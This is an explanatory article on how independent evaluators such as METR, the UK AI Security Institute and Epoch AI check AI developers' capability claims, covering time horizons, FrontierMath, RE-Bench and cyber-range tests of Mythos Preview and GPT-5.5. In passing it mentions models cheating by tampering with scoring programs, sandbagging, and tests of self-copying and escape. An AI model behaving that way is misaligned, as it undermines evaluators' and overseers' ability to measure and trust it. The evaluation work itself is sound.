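# Independent assessments of AI capabilities and how they compare with developers' own results

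## Who tests AI models and how a capability is measured

The companies that train the most advanced AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, test each model before release and publish many of the results. A small number of outside evaluators (government bodies, nonprofits and firms that test models they did not build) check some of those results. Their findings often differ from the developers', which can affect whether a model is judged to have passed the capability levels at which developers have promised to add safeguards.

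### What developers publish

Developers publish most of their results in a system card, a document released with a new model that covers its test results and safeguards. A card usually includes both ordinary benchmarks in programming or mathematics and tests for dangerous abilities, such as breaking into computer networks or helping someone make a biological weapon. These documents have grown long. Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, is more than 180 pages. Some developers also publish risk reports, in which they use test results and other evidence to argue how much danger their models pose.

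Developers usually define beforehand what counts as dangerous in a safety framework, a published policy that sets out which capabilities call for which safeguards. The best known are Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework. Each contains capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which stronger safeguards or reports are required. A threshold for cyber capability, for instance, might be the ability to break into well-defended systems without human help. The idea of tying safeguards to measured ability came partly from METR, a nonprofit evaluator that prototyped it, and many developers later adopted policies built on it.

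The developer sets the threshold, picks the tests and judges the outcome. It has a commercial reason to want high scores on benchmarks used to market a model, and low scores on tests where a high score would trigger costly safeguards. An outside check can therefore help catch both overstated and understated capabilities.

### The outside evaluators

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) measures what AI agents can do on their own. An agent is a model that uses software tools to work through many steps. METR began in 2022 as ARC Evals, a division of the Alignment Research Center, and became independent in December 2023, according to Wikipedia. Its list of evaluation reports starts with GPT-4 and Claude in March 2023. METR lists its tests of OpenAI's and Anthropic's models as partnerships with the developer, and its tests of the Chinese models DeepSeek and Qwen as having no company involvement.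 More recently, it has also studied whether agents take actions that no human intended, and whether anyone would catch them. Donations fund most of METR's work. It takes no money from AI companies and refuses gifts from employees of frontier developers, but it does use large amounts of free tokens from the companies, the units of text by which developers meter the use of a model.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is a research organisation within the British government's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. It has a budget of about £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff. ADS's *UK AI Security Institute established* records that it opened in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and took its present name in February 2025, when the responsible minister, Peter Kyle, promised that its work would not change. AISI began testing in November 2023 and had studied more than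 30 systems by late 2025, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. The subjects include hacking, chemistry and biology, a model's ability to copy itself or escape control, and the strength of developers' safeguards. Some tests are sets of questions. Others place a model in a cyber range, a simulated computer network where it attempts a multi-step attack, or measure how much better people do at a laboratory task with a model's help. The Trends Report pools its results and names no model or company, so readers can compare AISI's findings with a particular developer's claims only by using the institute's separate reports on single models.

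The American counterpart has changed its name twice. The Biden administration created it as the US AI Safety Institute, within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), and in late 2024 it published joint predeployment evaluations (tests of models before their public release) with the British institute. In June 2025 the Commerce Secretary turned it into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) directed it to make voluntary agreements with developers, assess foreign systems, and lead unclassified tests of capabilities that may threaten national security, with cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons as the priorities. In autumn 2026 the centre became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). NIST's *Center for Advancing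 Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* sets out much the same mandate. Most of the centre's published evaluations still carry the name CAISI.

By May 2026 the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story, reported that the centre's budget was $10 million a year, which is about an eighth of the British budget. It also reported that the centre had no permanent leader, that officials had asked its staff to report informally to a White House office, and that it had stopped publishing its research. The last claim is slightly overstated, because NIST's list of the centre's publications includes an item on GLM-5.3, a Chinese model from August 2026, and draft guidance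 open for comment until February 2027.

Epoch AI, a research nonprofit founded in 2022 and funded mainly by philanthropic grants, tracks trends in AI. Since late 2024 it has run FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems that OpenAI paid for. It also republishes other people's measurements. Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*, for example, takes its figures from METR, so it adds no independent evidence about them. Irregular, a venture-backed private security firm called Pattern Labs until 2025, tests how well models hack and how well they withstand attack, and sells this testing to AI developers. Its results often become public through the developers' own system cards.

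### How an outsider can check a claim

An evaluator can repeat the developer's test, run a different test of the same ability, or read the developer's evidence and judge whether the conclusion follows from it.

Repeating a test shows whether the published score depended on something specific to the developer's set-up, such as a large computing budget or a favourable choice of problems. It does little to expose defects in the test itself. For example, if the problems had leaked into the model's training data, the developer and the independent tester would get the same inflated score.

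Using a different test avoids that problem. If a developer reports that its model solves most of a set of hacking puzzles, and AISI then finds that the same model can take over a simulated network that AISI designed, two independent tests support the claim that the model can hack. But when two different tests disagree, it is hard to know at first whether the developer made a mistake or the tests measured different things.

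Outside evaluators cannot test some claims on their own. For example, the evidence for how much a company's own AI speeds up its research is in the company's internal records and its staff's experience, so an evaluator has to review the developer's argument. METR now lists reviews of developers' risk assessments alongside its model tests, as well as two longer risk assessment exercises from 2026. A review is limited by the evidence the company shares, and its value to the public also depends on whether the company may cut passages from the published version.

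### Why two honest tests of one model can disagree

The developer and the independent tester may not have tested the same model. Developers keep many checkpoints, or saved versions, of a model under one product name. AISI sometimes gets access before the public release, or gets a version with different safeguards from the public one. Safeguards alone can decide a result, because a model that refuses to write an attack program scores zero even if it could write one. NIST explains that developers therefore frequently give CAISI models with their safeguards reduced or removed. Testing the public version is equally legitimate, but it measures what an ordinary user can get out of the model rather than the model's full ability.

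Results also depend on elicitation, which covers the prompts, tools, computing budget and repeated attempts that an evaluator uses to draw out a model's best performance. An agent needs a scaffold, a program that lets the model run commands, read the results and carry on. On SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software repairs, AISI compared the strongest models in a bare scaffold with the best agents that outside programmers had built around such models. In late 2024 the better scaffolding raised the average success rate by almost 40%. A model with a larger token budget can reason and retry for longer, so it tends to solve more tasks. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how METR uses a small set of practice tasks to choose a scaffold, runs the real test on a separate, larger set, and then checks whether the model had enough tokens. Another evaluator could reasonably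 choose differently at each step.

Repeated attempts at a task can be scored in more than one way. If a model succeeds in 3 of 10 attempts, AISI's method gives it a score of 0.3. Under a rule that counts a task as solved when any attempt succeeds, the same attempts score 1. An attacker who can retry without penalty may care more about whether any attempt succeeds, while an employer who needs the job done quickly may care more about the average success rate.

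Scoring rules also reduce degrees of success to pass or fail. RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research problems that METR uses, gives continuous scores, but METR counts a run as a success only if it reaches the average score of people who worked for seven to nine hours. In early 2025, most of the models' partial progress therefore counted as zero. Evaluators also have to decide what to do when a model reaches the required score by cheating, for instance by tampering with the scoring program. METR uses keyword searches and language models to find suspicious runs, which several people then review.

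The choice of tasks can matter as much as anything above. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports a headline time horizon of 11 hours 59 minutes for Claude Opus 4.6, meaning roughly that the model succeeded half the time on tasks that take a skilled person that long. Removing the public tasks, about 15% of METR's set, lowered the figure to 7 hours 11 minutes, although the same change moved the result by only 5 to 10% for most models. Nearly all of the drop came from a handful of RE-Bench problems on which Opus 4.6 did far better than its predecessor, including one where the success rate rose from 0 to 100%. METR takes this as a sign that a few tasks can swing the result. Training on the public tasks could also have raised the score, but Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on them, and METR noted that the model is good at this type of optimisation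 problem in general. METR's interpretation seems right to me on the evidence it gives, and it means that two evaluators with slightly different task sets could have published 7 hours and 12 hours without either making an error.

A model that breaks into a simulated network even once, without cheating or having seen the solution, has shown that it can, whereas a failure shows only that this version did not succeed with these tools and this budget. AISI warns that it may be underestimating the most that models can do, because it often cannot fine-tune them (train them further on a particular kind of task), does not give them the largest possible computing budget, and does not always build special scaffolds. Outside testing has had this problem from the start. *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role* quotes a caveat about the early test of GPT-4, which said that the evaluators would still need the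 final version of the model, and fine-tuning of their own, to reach a reliable judgment. Models might also sandbag, or deliberately do worse than they could. AISI found that models can sometimes do this when told to, but by late 2025 it had no evidence that they do it spontaneously.

A claim that a model is below a capability threshold is therefore harder to support than a claim that the model has reached it. Outside testers can refute a developer's claim that a model lacks an ability by getting the model to demonstrate it. Their failure to elicit an ability that the developer reports is weaker evidence against the developer, who may simply have elicited it better. Passing a test is also limited evidence of real-world ability, because tidy tests leave out much of what makes real work, or a real attack, difficult.

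### The time horizon

METR's best-known measurement is meant to place very different models on one scale. An ordinary benchmark covers a narrow band of difficulty, so once models solve nearly all of it, it stops distinguishing between them. In a podcast interview, AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons*, the METR researcher explained that anyone tracking progress over many years had to compare unlike benchmarks by eye. METR instead graded tasks by how long they take people.

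*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) introduced the method in March 2025. The researchers assembled 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The tasks range from picking out which of four files is a shell script, which takes about a second, to work that takes many hours. Skilled professionals with an average of about five years' experience were timed on most of the tasks, and their more than 800 attempts took 2,529 hours in total. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times for successful attempts, which limits the effect of one very slow person. For 21 tasks, the researchers estimated the length instead. They then had each model try each task about eight times and scored every attempt as a success or a failure.

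The last step is to fit a curve for each model. METR assumes that the probability of success *p* depends on the task's length *t* in this way:

$$p = \sigma\big(\beta(\log h - \log t)\big), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

Here σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 1 and equals one half when *x* is zero. That happens when *t* equals *h*, so *h* is the 50% time horizon, the task length at which the curve predicts success half the time. The slope β determines how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. METR picks the values of *h* and β that make the observed successes and failures most likely, and gives less weight to each task that belongs to a large family of similar ones.

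Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the longest horizon in the original paper. Its 50% horizon was 59 minutes and its 80% horizon about 15 minutes, which together imply a slope very close to 1. For a 15-minute task, the gap between the natural logarithms of the 50% horizon and the task length is 4.08 − 2.71 = 1.37, and σ(1.37) gives a predicted success rate of about 0.80. For a four-hour task, or 240 minutes, the gap is 4.08 − 5.48 = −1.40, and the predicted rate is about 0.20. With a slope of 1, the predicted success rate is therefore 80% on a task a quarter as long as the 50% horizon and 20% on one four times as long. A flatter curve would spread these points out, so if the slope were 0.6 and the 50% horizon still 59 minutes, the 80% horizon would be about 6 minutes.

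The slope of the fitted curve can make the headline figure fall even when a model's results improve. Models occasionally fail tasks that should be trivial for them, and these failures flatten the curve. When METR tried giving Claude Opus 4.6 a perfect record on all tasks under 15 minutes, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, although this record was strictly better than its real one. Its 80% horizon almost doubled, to over 2 hours. The task lengths are also noisy. METR's analysis suggests that 80% of individual human times are within a factor of about three of a task's true length.

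Any single figure is therefore very uncertain. METR put Claude Opus 4.5 at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes, and a note on the limits of the method by one of the paper's main authors (METR, 2026) stresses that the uncertainty really is as large as the error bars indicate. The LessWrong post *How to game the METR plot* objects that only 14 of the tasks are between one and four hours long, the range in which the leading models of 2025 fell, and that their topics are public, so a developer could raise its score by training on similar material, perhaps without intending to. This objection weakens comparisons between two models of about the same date more than it weakens the long-run trend, which Kwa and colleagues estimated as a doubling every 212 days since 2019, with an interval of 171 to 249 days. An unusually easy or hard set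 of tasks shifts all the models' horizons in the same direction, so the slope of the trend stays more or less the same. The suite has since grown to about 230 tasks, but from May 2026 METR warned that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, though people often misread it as how long the model can run. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. The model's chance of success also varies among tasks of similar length, rather than being 50% on each. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, and on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on around a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

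The human used for comparison is skilled but new to the project, like a contractor in the first week. When Kwa and colleagues compared contractors with the people who maintained METR's own code, the contractors took 5 to 18 times as long to fix the same problems. Time horizons also vary with the kind of work. METR found that they were 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that involve looking at a screen and operating a computer than for software tasks.

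Real work is also messier than the test tasks. The original paper scored its longer tasks on 16 features that make work messy, such as having to coordinate with others in real time, and each extra feature lowered the success rate by about 8 percentage points. The average task had 3.2 of these features, while the paper estimates that writing a good research paper would have between 9 and 15.

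## Repeating a developer's own test: o3 on FrontierMath and Claude on RE-Bench

In two cases from 2025, a developer and an outside evaluator got very different scores on the same benchmark. OpenAI's score for its o3 model on FrontierMath, Epoch AI's mathematics benchmark, was about two and a half times the score Epoch later measured. On RE-Bench, METR's set of machine-learning research problems, Anthropic's score for one of its Claude models was less than half of METR's.

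### o3 on FrontierMath

OpenAI announced o3 on 20 December 2024, about four months before releasing it. The announcement included a score of 25.2% on FrontierMath, as The Decoder reported. Models such as GPT-4 and Gemini scored less than 2% at the time, according to Fortune (2025). More than 60 mathematicians had written the problems, and Epoch kept them unpublished so that the answers would not appear in models' training data. The answers are typically large integers or complicated symbolic expressions, so lucky guesses are rare.

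OpenAI released o3 and the smaller o4-mini on 16 April 2025. Two days later Epoch published its own result for the released version of o3. *OpenAI's o3* (Crouse, 2025) gives that result as close to 10%. o4-mini did better, at 15% to 19%.

| | OpenAI's result | Epoch AI's result |
|---|---|---|
| Published | 20 December 2024 | 18 April 2025 |
| Model | Pre-release o3 | Released o3 |
| Problems | 180 (November 2024 set) | 290 (February 2025 set) |
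| Computing budget | Undisclosed | 100,000 tokens per problem, Epoch's standard at the time |
| Score | 25.2% | About 10% |

Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* suggests that OpenAI may have used a more powerful scaffold, more computing power or an easier selection of problems. The model had also changed. Nobody has published how much each factor contributed to the gap, but the available numbers narrow down the possible explanations.

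A score of 25.2% on 180 problems is about 45 correct answers. If the set of 290 included all 180, and the released o3 had solved the same 45 but none of the 110 new problems, it would have scored about 16%. The change of problems can therefore explain at most about 10 of the 15 points, and only if a model that solved a quarter of the old problems would fail every new one.

The set-up probably explains more. OpenAI's announcement gave two scores for o3, one of 10% or less and one of 25% or more, without making clear why they differed. If both came from the same model and the same problems, the amount of computing power used and the method of combining attempts could account for nearly the whole gap.

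Later experiments with GPT-5 suggest which parts of a set-up matter, although the results may not carry over to o3. In Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* (2025), raising the budget tenfold, to a million tokens per problem, lifted GPT-5's score from 25% to 29%. GPT-5 had exceeded the smaller budget on only 3% of problems, so part of this gain may be chance. Repeated attempts raised the score much more, to 35% with two runs and 46% with 32, counting a problem as solved if any run solved it. A mathematician without an answer key would not get the full benefit of repeated attempts, because they would have to work out which of the different answers was right.

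ARC Prize, a nonprofit that tests AI on abstract puzzles, tested both the preview and released versions of o3. Its *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) reports that OpenAI confirmed the released o3 was a different model, tuned for chat and other products, and did not offer the preview's level of computing. On the ARC-AGI-1 puzzles, the preview had scored 76% with limited computing and 88% with the limits lifted. The released model scored 41% on its low reasoning setting and 53% on medium. A difference between testers cannot explain the drop, because ARC Prize ran the same benchmark both times. However, the drop combines the effects of the model and the computing budget, and OpenAI had trained the preview on 75% of the ARC-AGI-1 dataset.

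OpenAI's 25% was therefore probably a real result, but for a combination of model and computing power that its customers never got.

### OpenAI's access to the problems

OpenAI's access to the benchmark was another reason to doubt the 25%. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* disclosed that OpenAI had commissioned the 300 core problems and owned them. OpenAI also had the problems and their solutions, except for a set of 50 that Epoch was still finalising, for which it would receive only the problem statements. Many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known about this arrangement.

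Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch wrote in a reply to the LessWrong post *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI* that the contract had barred Epoch from naming its funder until around o3's launch, and that Epoch should have negotiated harder. Besiroglu added that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the problems. Several commenters answered that a company that can run a test as often as it likes can still improve its result without training on the questions, by using the scores to choose between versions of a model. Elliot Glazer, Epoch's lead mathematician, believed that OpenAI's score was legitimate but said that Epoch could not vouch for it before testing o3 on problems OpenAI had not seen.

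Epoch promised to tell future contributors about funding and data access, and it now publishes what OpenAI can access. According to Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*, OpenAI has all 290 private problems in Tiers 1–3, the main set, and the solutions to 237 of them. It also has 28 of the 48 private problems in Tier 4, a later set of research-level problems, with their solutions. Epoch can therefore check whether OpenAI's models do suspiciously well on the material OpenAI has. GPT-5.4 Pro solved 52% of the Tier 1–3 problems whose solutions OpenAI had and 42% of the rest. On Tier 4, it solved 25% of the problems OpenAI had and 55% of the rest. Neither difference was statistically significant.

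This is mildly reassuring. But OpenAI lacks the solutions to only 53 of the Tier 1–3 problems, so the difference on those tiers has a standard error of about 7.5 percentage points. The check would catch a model that had memorised the answers but could easily miss an unfair advantage of ten points.

In November 2025 Epoch also made the million-token budget its standard, because models were increasingly running out of tokens. This removed one of the more likely reasons for its scores to be lower than a developer's.

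### Claude on RE-Bench

RE-Bench gives a model a working but mediocre solution to a machine-learning problem and measures how far the model improves it. A score of 0 means the model made no improvement, and a score of 1 means it matched an expert's strong reference solution.

Anthropic reported scores of 0.21 for Claude Sonnet 3.6 (the informal name for the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet) and 0.24 for its successor, Sonnet 3.7, on a subset of the RE-Bench problems. Stein-Perlman (2025) points out in *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* that METR had previously obtained 0.51 from Sonnet 3.6 on the same subset. The 0.30 gap between the two testers' scores for Sonnet 3.6 is ten times the improvement Anthropic measured from Sonnet 3.6 to Sonnet 3.7.

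Anthropic noted that its scores were not directly comparable with METR's. Stein-Perlman assumes this was because Anthropic's elicitation was worse, perhaps for a good reason, and complains that the company did not explain. Different time limits, or keeping the best of several runs, could also produce a gap in scores, so poor prompts and tools may not account for all of it.

An error in this direction matters most when the test is meant to show that a model is safe. If a developer had promised stronger safeguards for any model scoring above a hypothetical threshold of 0.4, Anthropic's set-up would have put both models well below it, but METR's would have put the older one above it. People who later use or misuse the model can supply a tool that the developer's test left out, correct the format of an answer, or start again when the model gives up too early.

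Stein-Perlman gives other examples. Google DeepMind first reported a score of about 0.15 on its only test of AI research ability, then recalculated it to allow several attempts and got about 0.72. When other researchers repeated some of Meta's hacking tests with better elicitation, the score on one set rose from 5% to 100%. Anthropic once planned to count a task as passed if any of ten attempts succeeded, because it reasoned that a 10% success rate could probably be raised without much effort. But it later gave its models one attempt at AI research tasks.

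Stein-Perlman admits to cherry-picking these cases and says that Meta's model did not have dangerous hacking abilities. A developer can reach the right conclusion despite weak elicitation, but the test then doesn't justify that conclusion. A commenter on the post defends the developers' high thresholds because the tests require neither long-term memory nor continual learning, so a model may do well on them and still be of limited use in practice. This is a reasonable argument for a high threshold, but it doesn't justify measuring the model badly against that threshold.

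### What outsiders could check in the 2025 model reports

The RE-Bench discrepancy was discovered because METR had built the benchmark and published its own score. Outsiders have much less information about tests related to chemical and biological weapons, where developers often keep the questions private. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) used the STREAM checklist to examine how much three reports from spring 2025 disclosed about such tests. The reports covered OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. STREAM lists what a reader needs to know to assess a test, such as the number of questions, the exact model version, the elicitation method and the human scores for comparison.

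Of the 23 criteria in the comparison, 16 were met at least partly by at least one report, and 8 were met fully. No single test met as many as 16. The best-documented test in the o3 report met 11 of 20 applicable criteria at least partly, the best in Anthropic's report met 11 of 23, and the best in Google DeepMind's met 5 of 19. None of the three gave an example question, full details of the elicitation, or concrete conditions under which the developer would have changed its conclusion. An outsider therefore could not repeat the tests faithfully or tell which results would have counted as dangerous.

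The omissions could change how a reader understood the results. OpenAI's report gave o3 and its predecessor o1 the same score, 59%, on a virology troubleshooting test, which suggests no progress. OpenAI had used a version with one correct choice per question. SecureBio, which made the test, ran a harder version in which a model must pick every correct choice, and o3 scored 44% while o1 scored 35%. Google DeepMind's report compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models. When Reed and colleagues added scores for human experts, Gemini was ahead on three tests and plausibly level on the other three, although the experts had taken the harder version of the virology test.

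STREAM did not exist when the developers wrote these reports, and deciding whether a report meets a criterion takes some judgement. Two analysts usually scored each test separately, resolved their disagreements with the third author's help, and gave the companies a chance to object. Reed and colleagues chose some of the most detailed reports of the time, so the typical report of spring 2025 was probably worse.

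### FrontierMath in 2026

Models improved quickly on FrontierMath. GPT-5 Pro solved 13% of the problems in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, a record at the time, and GPT-5.4 Pro later reached 38%.

In May 2026, Epoch AI announced in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the benchmark's problems. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* documents the revised version of 12 June, which addressed errors in 42% of the problems by correcting 135 and removing 12. Epoch had originally estimated an error rate of 7%. Reruns on the same problems could not have exposed the errors, and scores from before and after the revision are not comparable.

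*GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's launch page for its September 2026 model, reports that the model scored 97.6% on the revised Tier 4, equivalent to 40 of the set's 41 private problems. The page also lists 87.8% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and 83.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's previous model. Each figure is the model's highest score at any effort setting.

With so few problems, one answer changes a score by 2.4 percentage points. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*, found that Fable 5.1's score on OpenAI's page went from 87.8% to 78% and then to 83% within about a day, while Astra's stayed the same. OpenAI replied that most evaluations have noise of a few percentage points, depending on the exact checkpoint, scaffold and run. The drop to 78% was larger than that, but it was a difference of only four problems. The listed score has since returned to 87.8%.

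Tier 4 is saturated, with scores this close to 100%, so an outside rerun can reveal little. An evaluator could still catch an invented or badly mistaken score. But better elicitation could add at most 2.4 points to Astra's result, so the benefit of a developer's better scaffold or larger budget would hardly show. If Astra got one more problem wrong in an outside evaluator's run than in OpenAI's, that would be almost no evidence about either set-up. The score also doesn't show how much harder a problem Astra could solve.

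On other tests, the set-up can still make a large difference. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports two scores for Astra on a newer set of puzzles. Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness, or scaffold, which lets a model carry forward notes it chooses to keep, and 99.9% with a harness that also preserves its hidden reasoning between requests. The higher score also cost less to obtain, at $19,000 rather than $26,000. OpenAI's table gives the 99.9% score, with a footnote about the changed settings.

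Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) introduced 68 questions posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, all unsolved as of August 2026. A model must prove or disprove each one in Lean, a language that lets a computer check proofs, using no more than $300 of computing and 72 hours. A pre-release version of Astra solved two, and four other models, including Fable 5.1 and GPT-5.6 Sol, solved none. With larger budgets, varied set-ups and repeated attempts, Astra solved five in all, at a total cost of more than $220,000, compared with about $20,000 for the standard run. Epoch does not count the extra three towards the benchmark score.

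Epoch fixed and published the budget partly because AI companies had disclosed little about how they got their best mathematical results. A developer that reports a higher score can now say how much it spent, which nobody outside OpenAI could determine for o3 in 2024. The benchmark will become less useful as published solutions eventually enter models' training data. Epoch plans to correct for this by excluding problems solved before a model's training cutoff and comparing models on the rest.

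## The UK institute's tests of Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5

In April 2026 Anthropic announced a model, Claude Mythos Preview, that it considered too good at hacking to release to the public. Outsiders could not repeat the tests behind this claim the way Epoch did with o3, because most of the evidence consisted of unfixed flaws in widely used software. AISI instead used its own hacking tasks and found the model more capable than any earlier one. Within weeks it got similar results from OpenAI's GPT-5.5, although a newer version of Mythos Preview then outperformed GPT-5.5.

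### What Anthropic claimed

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), announced on 7 April, said that AI models could now surpass "all but the most skilled humans" at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities. In a few weeks, Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities unknown to the software's makers, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic expected such abilities to spread soon, so it gave early access to eleven partners, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and to more than 40 other organisations that maintain critical software, so that they could fix their own flaws first. It did not plan a general release. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model, the company made this decision largely because of the model's cyber capabilities, and its Responsible Scaling Policy did not require it.

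Much of the numerical evidence compares Mythos Preview with Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's previous best model. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that Opus 4.6 turned known flaws in the Firefox browser into working exploits (programs that take advantage of a flaw) only twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview did so 181 times. Details in Anthropic's system card make this number a little less striking. The test had 250 trials and used a stripped-down copy of the browser's engine without some of its usual defences, and almost every success relied on the same two flaws. When Anthropic removed those two, Mythos Preview still did better than the older models.

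Carlini and colleagues also ran the models on about 7,000 entry points into open-source programs. Mythos Preview gained full control of ten fully patched targets, while Opus 4.6 did not gain full control of any.

Outsiders could not verify much of this. More than 99% of the vulnerabilities were still unpatched, so Anthropic could not safely describe them. For some, it published cryptographic hashes, short codes computed from its private reports. Once the reports come out, anyone can use the hashes to check that Anthropic has not altered the reports since publishing the hashes. Anthropic's contractors checked 198 vulnerability reports by hand and agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89% of cases. That is a good rate, but 198 is a small share of the thousands Anthropic counted.

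### How AISI tests hacking ability

AISI has a suite of 95 tasks at four levels of difficulty, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. In a typical task, the model must find and exploit a weakness in a target system to retrieve a hidden piece of text, called the flag. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* explains that on the two harder levels a model gets up to 50 million tokens per attempt, and that AISI averages its success rate over five attempts. No model could complete an expert-level task before April 2025.

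These tasks test individual skills, but a real attack links many steps across many machines, so AISI also built two cyber ranges. The Last Ones simulates a company network of around 20 machines in four sections, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. The model must complete 32 steps to reach and steal protected data, which AISI estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. Cooling Tower simulates a seven-step attack on an industrial control system, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*.

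AISI gave the newest models ten attempts at a range, with up to 100 million tokens per attempt, a thousand times the token budget Epoch gave o3 for each FrontierMath problem. The scaffold condenses the record of earlier work to keep such long attempts going, as *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) explains. AISI reports how many attempts reach the end and the average number of steps completed, which gives credit for partial progress.

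### The results

AISI first tested an early checkpoint of Mythos Preview. It completed The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts, which no model had done before. It averaged 22 of the 32 steps, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6, the next best model. It did not complete Cooling Tower, the industrial range. Anthropic's system card summarises results from unnamed outside testers that closely match AISI's, including the failure on the industrial range.

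AISI later received a newer checkpoint of Claude Mythos Preview. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, from May 2026, reports that this checkpoint completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10, making it the first model to finish Cooling Tower. Anthropic's partners received the same checkpoint, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations*. AISI's April results therefore understated the capabilities of the model in use.

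Published accounts differ on whether GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones in one, two or three of ten attempts. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), dated 23 April, gives one in ten, from AISI's predeployment evaluation. A week later AISI published its own report, from which Digital Watch and Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) took the figure of two in ten. AISI's May post gives three in ten, which is the institute's most recent figure and so the best one to use. The post does not explain the increase, but AISI may have tested a different version, since The Decoder labels the OpenAI model in the accompanying chart GPT-5.5-Cyber, apparently the version for vetted security professionals.

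| Model | Results published (2026) | The Last Ones | Cooling Tower | Expert tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, early checkpoint | April | 3 of 10 | Not completed | 73%, later 68.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | April | Not completed | Not completed | 52.4% |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 April | 1 of 10 | Not completed | 66.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 30 April | 2 of 10 | Not completed | 71.4% |
| Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint | May | 6 of 10 | 3 of 10 | Not given |
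| GPT-5.5 | May | 3 of 10 | Not completed | Not given |

The expert-task figures look more precise than they are. OpenAI's card gives AISI's margins of error, and these reveal how small the test is. GPT-5.5 solved 90.5% of the expert tasks in at least one of five attempts, with a margin of 12.9 percentage points. If this is an ordinary 95% interval, it fits a set of 21 tasks, of which GPT-5.5 solved 19:

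$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.905 \times 0.095}{21-1}} \approx 0.129$$

Five attempts at each of 21 tasks make 105 attempts, so GPT-5.5's average of 71.4% would be 75 successes and Mythos Preview's 68.6% would be 72. A difference of three successes is too small to rank one model above the other, and The Decoder notes that it falls within the margin of error. The unexplained drop in Mythos Preview's score from 73% to 68.6% would be five successes. GPT-5.4's 52.4% would be 55 successes, so GPT-5.5's improvement of 20 is much larger than either of these differences.

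The counts from the ranges are noisy too. Two models that each had a 45% chance of completing The Last Ones would differ by three or more completions in ten attempts about a quarter of the time. The newer Mythos Preview's six completions to GPT-5.5's three are therefore weak evidence by themselves that it is the stronger model, though its three completions of Cooling Tower, where GPT-5.5 had none, also suggest this.

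GPT-5.5 passed 14 of the 15 scenarios (93%) that OpenAI ran on its own ranges, up from 11 for GPT-5.4. This is compatible with AISI's finding that GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones in one in ten attempts, because OpenAI counts a scenario as passed if any of 16 attempts succeeds. Under that rule, a model with a 10% chance of completing The Last Ones on each attempt would pass it about 81% of the time. The two sets of scenarios also differ in difficulty.

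### What AISI confirmed and what it corrected

AISI confirmed that Mythos Preview was an advance. It was the first model to complete a long attack in AISI's tests, which Anthropic had no part in designing. AISI concluded that the model could attack at least small, weakly defended company networks on its own once it had been given access.

Anthropic's announcement, however, was mainly about finding and exploiting unknown flaws in software that experts had examined for years, such as operating systems and browsers. AISI's ranges instead contain common weaknesses, such as outdated software and reused passwords. A model could be very good at attacking a badly maintained network without being able to find a new flaw in a browser.

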